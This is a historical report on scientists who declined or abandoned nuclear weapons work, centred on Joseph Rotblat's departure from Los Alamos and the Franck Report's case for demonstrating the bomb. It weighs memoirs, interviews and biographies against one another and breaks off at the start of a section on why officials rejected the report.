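# Scientists who refused or left nuclear weapons work, and the moral authority they gained

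## The weapons projects and the choices open to their scientists

Physicists discovered the reaction behind nuclear weapons, urged governments to build them and designed the first ones, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A few scientists would not take part. Some turned down invitations, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left during the war, and others refused weapons work after it ended. Several later campaigned for arms control (agreements that limit or regulate weapons) or disarmament (removing them). Their refusal may have contributed less to their later influence than it seems, because some of them also knew a great deal about bombs and some could reach people in government.

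### Fission bombs and hydrogen bombs

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. In late 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin fired neutrons (uncharged particles found in the atomic nucleus) at uranium and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. The products weighed less than the original nucleus because some of its mass had turned into energy. Each split also released neutrons, usually two, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling explains in *The Manhattan Project* (2010) that a controlled chain reaction could supply heat and power, while an unchecked one would cause an enormous explosion.

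The hard part of building a bomb was obtaining the material. Uranium-235, the useful form of uranium, makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal, and separating it took vast factories. The alternative was plutonium, an artificial element that forms inside a nuclear reactor. With either one, designers have to keep the material below its critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, until detonation. The Hiroshima bomb, which had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, fired one piece of uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze plutonium inwards.

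A hydrogen bomb gets its energy by fusing light nuclei. Fusion needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the weapon uses a fission bomb as its detonator. Physicists at first called it the "Super". *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts the proposed weapon at a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which was a thousand times stronger than the five-ton bombs of the European war. Its fuel cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fission fuel, and only the amount of fuel limited the size of the explosion. The leading physicists knew roughly how powerful a Super could be before anyone had tested even a fission bomb. In May 1945 Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told a government committee that it might equal 10 to 100 million tons of TNT.

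### Los Alamos and Chicago

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build fission bombs, and British scientists took part in it. The Army took charge in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in command. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion on factories, new towns and university research. The project's plants enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

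The scientists most relevant to this report worked at two laboratories. Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, opened in spring 1943 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, and its staff designed and built the bombs. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago was responsible for working out how to make plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on December 2, 1942, and the laboratory later designed the reactors for Hanford. It then became less important. The chemical company DuPont took over construction, and Gosling describes the Chicago scientists as serving mainly as DuPont's consultants, while Los Alamos worked at full capacity until the first test in July 1945.

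Most of the organised wartime objection came from Chicago, probably in part because scientists there had a lighter workload. *The Franck Report* (2011), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, observes that Met Lab scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at the other sites. But by the time they were free enough to object, little of their remaining work was essential to the project, so a walkout would have disrupted Groves's plans much less in Chicago than at Los Alamos.

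### The fear of a German bomb

Scientists most often said they joined because they feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. The fear was reasonable, since Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin and Germany still had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalled that the scientists thought in terms of deterrence, believing that only the threat of immediate retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb if he got one.

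It is harder to say how many of them really joined out of fear of Germany. The claim by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) that the refugees and their American and British colleagues did so "to a man" looks too strong. In the memoir essay excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat agreed that Germany was the main motive for many, but he thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide its use. Some of the testimony comes from people who had a case to make. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) called fear of Germany "the compelling reason" for building the bomb, but the Chicago committee behind it was by then arguing against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Einstein's letter is better evidence because he wrote it before the bomb existed, so regret about the bomb could not have influenced his account.

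The fear of a German bomb was mistaken. According to *The Race for the Bomb*, by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Germany decided at the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Allies did not know this, so Groves sent an intelligence mission, codenamed Alsos, into Europe to find out. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents at Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapon and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

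So the main stated reason for the project lapsed before there was a bomb, and the work went on. Groves and the Army's chief of staff had already accepted in August 1944 that Japan would probably be the target. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On this view, Szilard, who pressed for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945, had not really changed his mind, because the project's purpose had changed. That is persuasive for Szilard, but it does not explain the larger number who saw the purpose change and kept working. The CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even with Germany close to defeat.

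### What secrecy prevented

Part of the explanation is that most people on the project knew very little about it. Groves compartmentalized information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. Many found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

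Scientists at Los Alamos had more freedom, at least within the site. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could talk across divisions. But the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records that Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and engineering details at Oak Ridge and the Met Lab, although Los Alamos needed that information. From December 1943 censors read personal mail. Security officers monitored some long-distance telephone calls, and a scientist needed clearance to visit another laboratory.

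Secrecy made a decision of conscience difficult in two ways. A scientist could not easily learn the facts it might depend on, such as how far the German bomb project had got or which city the Army had in mind as a target. Nobody could refuse in public either, so a wartime refusal could deprive the project of one person's labour but could not warn the public. When Rotblat left, the security chief at Los Alamos insisted that he keep his reason to himself.

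The scientists' remaining option was to go through official channels, which were limited. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Gosling describes the panel as the connection between the scientists and the policymakers. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, were already worried in 1944 about a postwar arms race with the Soviet Union, but Galison and Bernstein found that they concealed these fears from the project's scientists.

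### Four choices

A scientist with misgivings about nuclear weapons had four broad options:

- Never join. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who with her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what Hahn and Strassmann had seen, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb.
- Leave. Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.
- Object from inside. James Franck and his committee at the Met Lab, Szilard among them, urged the government in June 1945 to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan.
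- Decline later work. After President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would try to develop the hydrogen bomb, some physicists refused to work on it.

Scientists can abstain from weapons work, withholding their own labour, by never joining a project, leaving it or declining later work. Those who object from inside dissent without abstaining, because they dispute the project's aims or use but continue to work for it.

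Meitner's refusal is the clearest of these. The National Park Service dates her invitation to work on the bomb to 1942 and quotes her as saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" *Lise Meitner Quotes*, from Today in Science History, gives the date as 1943, citing Ruth Sime's biography, and says she was invited to join Frisch and other British scientists at Los Alamos. The later date is more likely, because Los Alamos did not open until spring 1943.

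Some scientists are harder to classify. Isidor Rabi disliked the idea of a military laboratory and never moved to Los Alamos, but he became a valued consultant to it, so he hardly abstained. Others changed their minds. Fermi endorsed work on the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, urged it again from early 1947 and condemned it in October 1949, though he reluctantly concluded that America would have to build it if the Soviets did. Galison and Bernstein use reversals like this one to argue against the common view that scientists were split into two fixed camps.

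### From Einstein's letter to Pugwash

The order of events matters for judging these choices. Franck's committee reported after Germany had surrendered, and the hydrogen bomb became a major issue for American scientists only after the first Soviet atomic test. Most of the dates up to 1947 come from Gosling, and the later ones come from Galison and Bernstein and from Rotblat.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
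| August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt about uranium bombs |
| September 1942 | Groves takes command of the Manhattan Project |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves a chain reaction in Chicago |
| Spring 1943 | Los Alamos opens |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit finds that Germany has no bomb |
| December 1944 | Rotblat leaves for Britain |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| June 1945 | Franck's committee sends its report to the Secretary of War |
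| July 16, 1945 | First test of a fission bomb, in New Mexico |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy; Soviet opposition defeats the plan by January 1947 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first fission bomb |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman announces work on the hydrogen bomb |
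| Early 1954 | The United States tests a deliverable hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll |
| July 9, 1955 | Bertrand Russell presents a manifesto on nuclear war, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death |
| July 1957 | Scientists from East and West hold the first Pugwash conference, a private meeting in Nova Scotia |

### Four sources of influence

The press conference of July 1955 illustrates what might make people listen to a scientist. Russell, a philosopher, had gathered eleven signatures, including his own, for a warning about the hydrogen bomb. He worried that reporters would ask technical questions he could not answer, so he asked Rotblat, the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project, to chair the conference.

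Russell wanted Rotblat's technical authority. People would believe Rotblat about how the bomb worked and what it would do, because he knew. After the Bikini test, he had analysed the fallout that landed on a Japanese fishing boat and deduced that the bomb had three stages (fission, fusion and fission again), which accounted for the huge quantity of radioactive debris.

Moral authority, by contrast, means that people listen to someone about what ought to be done because they trust that person's integrity. If a reporter took the plea for peace more seriously after learning that Rotblat had given up his post at Los Alamos, the reporter would have been granting him moral authority, without needing to understand any physics.

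Moral standing is a person's right to criticise others, and taking part in what they criticise may weaken it. A hostile questioner could have asked a man who had worked on the first atomic bomb what right he had to reproach the people building hydrogen bombs. The question would not have affected his technical authority.

Scientists can also have influence through access to the officials who make decisions. Rotblat did not gain that access by addressing the journalists who filled the hall in London. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel had it in 1945, whatever the public thought of their characters. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because a scientist with access may change a decision without anyone outside the room hearing of it.

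Scientists did not always claim moral authority. Franck's committee wrote that its members "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They based their right to be heard on their knowledge of the science and of a danger that secrecy hid from everyone else.

These advantages are hard to separate because one person often had several of them from the same source. Rotblat could explain the bomb because he had helped to build one, and he could give up the work only because he had first agreed to do it. Meitner had no weapons work to answer for, but she also had no inside knowledge of bomb design to share with the press.

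## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Rotblat is the usual example of a scientist who gave up work on the bomb for reasons of conscience. The story comes mostly from "Leaving the Bomb Project", an essay he published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, forty years after he left. Its main claim, that he asked to leave because he had learned that Germany was not building a bomb, is probably true. But he misremembered some details, he had other reasons for leaving, and his superiors had their own reasons for letting him go.

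### Why he joined

Rotblat was one of the first physicists to think seriously about a bomb. Early in 1939, at a laboratory in Warsaw, he showed by experiment that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons. Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, explains that Rotblat could do this within a week because he happened to have uranium. He had used a block of gold for many experiments, but it had to go back to the Bank of Poland's vaults every evening, so he had switched to uranium to avoid the daily trips.

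He then calculated that a chain reaction could run its course in less than a microsecond, which meant an explosion. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples.

That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He went back to Warsaw in August to collect his wife, Tola, but she was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel. During the visit, he asked his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the calculations. He would not tell Rotblat what to do, but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat described the conversation to the historian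 Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

Rotblat returned to England alone, days before Germany invaded Poland. Poland's rapid defeat convinced him to act, and by the end of November he had proposed to Chadwick that they investigate the bomb. He justified the work to himself as deterrence, an argument he later rejected. According to Martin Underwood's biography, *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he concluded after Hiroshima that Hitler would have used the weapon whatever the consequences.

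Rotblat probably contributed more to the bomb in Liverpool than at Los Alamos. He and two assistants used the university's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to measure how neutrons behave in uranium. They finished by mid-1941, and Chadwick summarised the results in the Maud report, the British study of whether a bomb was feasible. Finney considers this work critical to starting a serious bomb programme.

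### Ten months in New Mexico

An agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill required everyone on the British team to be a British subject. Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, took citizenship overnight. Rotblat refused, because he meant to go home to Poland after the war, and his colleagues left for America without him. Chadwick then persuaded Groves to make an exception.

Rotblat told Sherwin that he reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but he probably arrived around the beginning of March. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, noted in a comment on Wellerstein's blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves's appointment book lists a visit from Rotblat to Groves's Washington office at 8:30 a.m. on February 25.

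At Los Alamos Rotblat studied the gamma rays that accompany fission. An accident at the cyclotron exposed him to about 150 rads of radiation and left him severely ill for days, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also sat on the coordinating council, where section heads discussed their progress, so he knew more about the project than most people at Los Alamos. But The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* (2005), an obituary by Brian Cathcart, judges that he made no significant scientific contribution to the bomb and adds that he sometimes complained of having nothing to do.

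Rotblat lodged at first with the Chadwicks, and in March Groves came to dinner. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that Groves said the real purpose in making the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Nobody replied. Rotblat was shocked because the Soviet Union was an ally, thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, added to Rotblat's unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much money and labour the Americans were using, and that they still had not solved some basic problems. Germany could hardly match that effort while losing a war. Rotblat said in 1998 that he had realised this as soon as he arrived, but had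 kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut.

Rotblat lost that last reason for staying in October 1944, according to the Sherwin interview. Chadwick, who by then ran the British mission from Washington, visited and told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Within days Rotblat said he wanted to leave.

### The dossier and the voyage home

Chadwick was displeased and warned that the request would cause a great deal of unpleasantness with the Americans. Rotblat reported to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, but he still needed a release from the security chief, Captain Peer de Silva. When Chadwick raised the matter, de Silva showed him a thick dossier. Security agents had concluded that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

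The agents' account had some basis in fact. Rotblat had been visiting a young Englishwoman in Santa Fe, who was in New Mexico for medical treatment. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. However, the agents had also recorded dates and places, and Rotblat could prove he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless.

It is unclear how discreet Rotblat had been. Cathcart thought he had been too open about his work, and that a friend of the woman's had embellished what she heard. But The Independent also printed part of an unpublished article in which Rotblat maintained that he and the woman never talked about the bomb. He suspected that a janitor had overheard them and invented the rest. In 1950 the FBI traced the woman to California, where she flatly denied the story.

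De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola. He admitted to Sherwin that this was partly true, since he had heard nothing from her for years. His colleagues gave him a party, and he said goodbye to Oppenheimer without discussing any of this.

On the way home, Rotblat spent a few days with the Chadwicks in Washington. Chadwick helped him load a box of his research notes, letters and other records onto the New York train. When Rotblat reached New York, the box was missing, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

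### Why the others stayed

Many scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he wondered why they did not leave when he did. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. In 1998 he added that Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war had changed many people's minds. A few agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. In 2001, Rotblat said inertia was much of the reason they stayed.

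Rotblat's account of his colleagues' reasons is not strong evidence of what they thought in 1944. De Silva's order barred him from discussing the question with anyone once he had announced he was leaving, so the explanations he reports come from earlier conversations or from much later ones, when his colleagues had had years to settle on a good reason. The admission about careers is probably reliable, because few people would make that up.

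In *Bombs and Poetry*, a lecture at Oxford, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1982) quoted a letter of October 4, 1944, in which Oppenheimer assured Groves that the laboratory was under a directive to produce weapons and would adhere to it rigorously. Dyson concluded that Oppenheimer had subordinated his own judgement, and that of his colleagues, to military authority. This helps to explain why the laboratory as a whole did not pause. It explains less well why individuals stayed, since Rotblat asked to leave that same month, if his memory was right, and was on a ship by Christmas.

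### How well the account holds up

Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he had left the personal elements out of his account, but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". His biographer, Andrew Brown, tried to restore them in *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012). Brown could use Rotblat's papers, which the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge had recently released, according to a review of the book in *Times Higher Education*.

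Brown argues that Rotblat was pushed out. Wellerstein heard Brown make the case at a meeting in 2012 and summarised it. At Britain's insistence, Groves had let some French scientists work on the project in Canada. Once the Germans had left France, these scientists wanted to go back to Paris and see their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves feared what they might tell him, and a diplomatic row between Washington and London followed. It would have suited Chadwick to remove everyone who was not British from his mission, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

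This argument depends heavily on dates. Wellerstein puts the start of the French row in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the row cannot have prompted him, although it may explain why Chadwick and the Americans became willing to let him go. If he only heard about the state of the German bomb project after Goudsmit's discovery at Strasbourg in November, his request came within a few weeks of the row, which makes Brown's version more plausible.

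The October date rests on Rotblat's memory. Sherwin was surprised that anyone had known so early, but Rotblat said he was sure. In a recollection published in the New York Review of Books in 2005, a writer who had corresponded with Rotblat by e-mail connected the news to Strasbourg, but he only presumed that Groves had passed it to Chadwick. The earlier date still seems somewhat more likely. Norris thinks that Groves himself was not convinced until the end of November or the beginning of December, which would have left Rotblat about three weeks to hear the news, ask to leave, refute the spying charge and travel to the East Coast.

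Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes him on the "very obvious advantages" for British physics of Rotblat's return. Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons than anyone then in England, and he had a lot of information about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. So he left the bomb project for a job under the same boss, who wanted what he had learned there. He may still have asked to leave on grounds of conscience, but the break was less dramatic than "walked out" suggests.

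Norris also questioned why Rotblat did not leave in April 1944 if the remark was such a shock. Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, on the 1st to the 3rd and the 25th to the 29th, and Norris thinks the dinner more likely took place during the later visit. Rotblat then stayed for another eight months.

Rotblat probably left because of the news about Germany, not because of the remark at the dinner. He was working on the bomb because of Germany, and until the autumn he could not rule out a German bomb. In his 2005 correspondence, he said that the dinner had shocked him but that the news had decided him. Popular accounts often make the dinner the turning point, probably because it is the most dramatic part of the story.

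Wellerstein finds Rotblat's account of Groves's remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and his versions differ. In 1985 he had Groves calling the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, but in 1989 they were only "one purpose", a much less startling thing for a general to say. Rotblat may have told one colleague, Martin Deutsch, about the remark, but he was not certain. The remark does fit Groves's testimony at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Groves said that within about two weeks of taking charge he had no doubt that Russia was the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. Brown has suggested that Groves may have been testing Rotblat's loyalty. Barton Bernstein, the historian who wrote *In Any Light* with Galison, had questioned Rotblat's memory. He called Brown's suggestion responsible but did not adopt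 it.

Other details are less certain. Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents in the box that disappeared, yet the Churchill Archives Centre holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. Accounts of the order to keep quiet also differ. In the 1985 essay, de Silva "insisted" that he not discuss his reason for leaving. In the 2005 recollection, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Atom Bomb Einstein and Me*, he said they let him go on condition that he did not contact his colleagues at all.

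The documents support the outline of the story: Rotblat refused citizenship, Groves granted a waiver and made visits in March, Rotblat was accused of spying, Chadwick wanted him back, and he left in December. The evidence for the conversations and for his motive is what he said decades later. A letter from 1944 giving his real reason would be surprising, since he had agreed to hide it.

Brown more recently concluded that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985 but "no less noble". They were clearly more complicated. "No less noble" is fair if Rotblat would have asked to leave without the pull of Poland and his wife, which nobody can know. It counts in his favour that he called for a moratorium on nuclear research after Hiroshima, since he would have had little reason to start that argument if he had only wanted to go home. Underwood notes that the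 harshest opposition came from left-wing physicists, including Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, who thought a moratorium would leave the United States with a monopoly.

### When his reason became public

People could admire Rotblat for leaving only once they knew he had. The story was public by May 1982, when Dyson told the audience at his Oxford lectures that only one man at Los Alamos had paused when Germany was beaten, and that Rotblat had resigned "to his everlasting credit". Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that the story was apparently not on the public record until the 1985 essay, which is at least three years too late.

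Dyson dated Rotblat's departure to May 9, 1945, which he gave as the day the war in Europe ended, but Rotblat had left more than four months earlier. The mistake suggests that Dyson was repeating something he had heard rather than a published account. Some physicists evidently knew the story, at least roughly, before 1982.

Rotblat told Sherwin that for a long time he did not want to talk about his departure from Los Alamos. He said he wrote the essay only because the *Bulletin* asked and John Holdren, a member of its board of editors, pressed him. Holdren agreed to do Rotblat a favour on condition that he write it. Holdren was also active in Pugwash, so at least one colleague there seems to have known that Rotblat had a story to tell. Rotblat also said that he felt free to discuss these matters once he was back in Britain, and he may have told friends at any time after 1945.

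But few people outside those circles can have known about it. Sherwin was embarrassed to have missed it when he wrote a history of the Manhattan Project. Greg Mitchell edited *Nuclear Times*, a leading antinuclear magazine, when the essay came out. In *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* (2023), he remembers it as a startling article by a physicist he had never heard of.

The public record therefore starts in May 1982 at the latest, and the story became widely known only from 1985, when Pugwash was more than 25 years old. When Rotblat chaired Russell's press conference in 1955, the journalists could have learned that he had worked on the bomb, but they probably did not know that he had left on principle.

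### What leaving cost him, and what he did next

When Rotblat left, he was accused of spying and ordered to keep silent, and he may have lost some papers. Leaving did not hurt his career at first. He returned to Liverpool with instructions to restart the cyclotron, and he ran the department well enough that Chadwick praised him to Ernest Lawrence, the cyclotron's inventor. His case suggests that the colleagues who stayed because they feared for their careers may have overestimated the risk of leaving, although few of them had a supporter like Chadwick to return to.

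In March 1945, Rotblat's brother-in-law wrote to tell him that the Nazis had murdered Tola and her mother at the Belzec extermination camp. This news had nothing to do with his decision to leave Los Alamos. Several other relatives had survived, and to help them reach Britain he applied for the citizenship he had refused in 1943.

Rotblat continued in nuclear physics after he left the bomb project, and for about five years he helped rebuild the field in Britain. He and Chadwick planned a synchrocyclotron, a more powerful accelerator. Finney describes how Rotblat talked to steel manufacturers about larger magnet castings, which raised the design energy from about 250 to 400 million electron volts. He put the machine in the crypt of an unfinished cathedral because the sunken site would help contain the radiation. He also worked for the government's Nuclear Physics Subcommittee and led a panel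 on photographic emulsions for detecting particles.

None of this was weapons design, but some of it was close to the British bomb programme. The subcommittee reported to the Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, which Prime Minister Clement Attlee had set up because of the atomic bomb. According to Brown's 2012 talk, Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme, although he had stopped working on weapons himself.

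Rotblat's essay makes his move to medicine sound quicker than it was. He wrote that the bomb had convinced him to decide for himself how his work would be used, and that he therefore turned to medicine. Brown dates that resolution to the weeks after Hiroshima, but Rotblat did not apply for a chair in medical physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London until 1949, and started in 1950.

That second departure hurt his career more than the first. Chadwick fought to keep him, and finally told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never be elected if he went to the hospital. "He was right," Rotblat told Brown in 1994. Peierls then took up Rotblat's case, and the society elected him the next year, when he was 86. Chadwick had thought his election was near even after he left Los Alamos, so the 45-year wait was due to his leaving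 nuclear physics.

### Was he the only one?

Most accounts describe Rotblat's departure as unique. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail, and Rotblat described himself as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project. In The Independent, however, Cathcart counted him as one of only two who quit Los Alamos in this way, but did not name the other.

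Holdren's narrow wording is the easiest to defend, though nobody can be sure that even this version is correct. Anyone else who left for similar reasons would probably have received the same order to keep quiet. Rotblat's case stayed out of public view for decades, even though he was a prominent campaigner whose friends pressed him to write about it. A less well-known physicist could easily have left and never told anyone.

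Other physicists also refused. Meitner turned the work down outright, and *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of Brown's biography, lists her and Max Born, a German refugee and a founder of quantum mechanics, among the leading physicists who would have nothing to do with the wartime project. A reader's comment on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome. A comment is thin evidence, but Rasetti's refusal is well known among historians of physics.

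Rabi advised Los Alamos without joining it, which shows that the line between refusing weapons work and taking part in it was not always clear. He had called the bomb "the culmination of three centuries of physics" in criticism. Oppenheimer replied in February 1943, in a letter that Dyson quotes, that he would take a different stand if he saw it that way, but that to him the bomb was a military weapon to be developed in time of war.

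Scientists who never joined the bomb project arguably have a better moral record than Rotblat, who worked on it for five years. They are less famous than he is, perhaps because his change of mind makes a better story.

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, is the most useful comparison. Wilson also had qualms but, as Mitchell says, kept working on the bomb to the end. In *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary from around 1980, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated.

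When Sherwin asked what had made him different, Rotblat answered modestly that in any large group somebody will be at one end of the spectrum. He also felt more responsible than people whom others had recruited, because he believed he had started the work in England himself. His circumstances probably mattered too. He had little to do, a superior outside Oppenheimer's chain of command and a cyclotron waiting for him in Liverpool, whereas Wilson had a group to run and an American laboratory that depended on him.

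## The Franck Report: objecting without leaving

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago signed the Franck Report, asking the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. None of them had refused to work on the weapon, and they continued their jobs while objecting to its use. Their objections reached the office of the Secretary of War, whereas Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos six months earlier, could tell nobody why he had left. Officials rejected the scientists' advice within ten days, but the report later became one of the best-known documents in arms control.

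### The seven signatories

The chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel Prize-winning German physicist. His grandson von Hippel (2010), in *James Franck*, describes how Franck had already seen scientists introduce a new weapon. In the First World War he served in the German project to break the Allied lines with chlorine gas, and he later tested gas masks in a room full of poison gas. In 1933 he resigned his chair at Göttingen in protest against the Nazi law that dismissed Jewish civil servants, although the law exempted him as a war veteran.

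Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, asked Franck to run its chemistry division. Franck agreed to join in exchange for Compton's promise that, if the United States got the bomb before anyone else, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

The other six were Donald Hughes, a physicist; J. J. Nickson, a doctor in the biology division; Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist; Glenn Seaborg, whose team did the plutonium chemistry and who later headed the Atomic Energy Commission; J. C. Stearns; and Szilard. A Dr. Stearns, apparently the same man, attended the Target Committee's meeting in Oppenheimer's office on May 10, 1945, where officers and scientists discussed which Japanese cities to bomb.

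Scientists in Chicago had been talking about the consequences of the bomb since 1944. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They got round this by scheduling small meetings in a room with a large anteroom, where everyone else could talk while they waited.

On June 2, 1945, Compton told his staff about the Interim Committee. Franck wrote a first draft of the report on June 5, and the next day Compton appointed six panels to consider the postwar future of nuclear energy, choosing Franck to lead the one on social and political questions. The panel finished on June 11. Rabinowitch drafted the final text, but he later credited Franck and Szilard with the part people remember, its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

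### The argument for a demonstration

Franck's committee started from the premise that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. The Franck Report pointed out that foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and that Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940. Nor could the Americans monopolize the world's uranium. Czechoslovakia had some, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, would very probably find more. The committee expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years and to draw level in eight to ten.

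The committee thought the United States could not keep itself safe by building more bombs than anyone else, because a bigger stockpile does not stop a surprise attack and might provoke one from a rival that feared falling behind. American industry was also concentrated in a few large cities, so without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could see was to scatter factories and people across the country, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

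The Franck Report argued that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. The committee thought mistrust was the only obstacle, since the Russians would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad as much as the Americans dreaded losing their own cities. But it warned that a government that secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and dropped it without warning would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas, but polls showed that the public opposed using it even to shorten the war with Japan.

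The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, then still mainly a name for the wartime allies, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. In the long run, an international board could ration uranium ore, or allow unlimited production and track every pound mined. Either system would need real controls, because no country could risk its existence by relying on another's signed promise.

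The committee also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, an arms race was coming anyway and the United States should postpone even a demonstration. The delay would lengthen the American lead while rivals had to guess whether a bomb would work. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument because, as the committee conceded in its summary, a long secret build-up was unlikely to reassure Moscow.

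Very little of the Franck Report is a moral argument. It mentions the wholesale destruction of civilian life mainly to predict how other people would react to it. The committee argued that the case for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". This was probably a sensible way to address officials whose air force had been burning Japanese cities for months, but it left the committee open to a reply in the same terms, that using the bomb would save more lives than it took.

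Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites Sherwin's observation that Truman's advisers, like the scientists, expected an attack on Japan to shock the Russians. The advisers, however, thought the shock would be useful.

### Why officials said no

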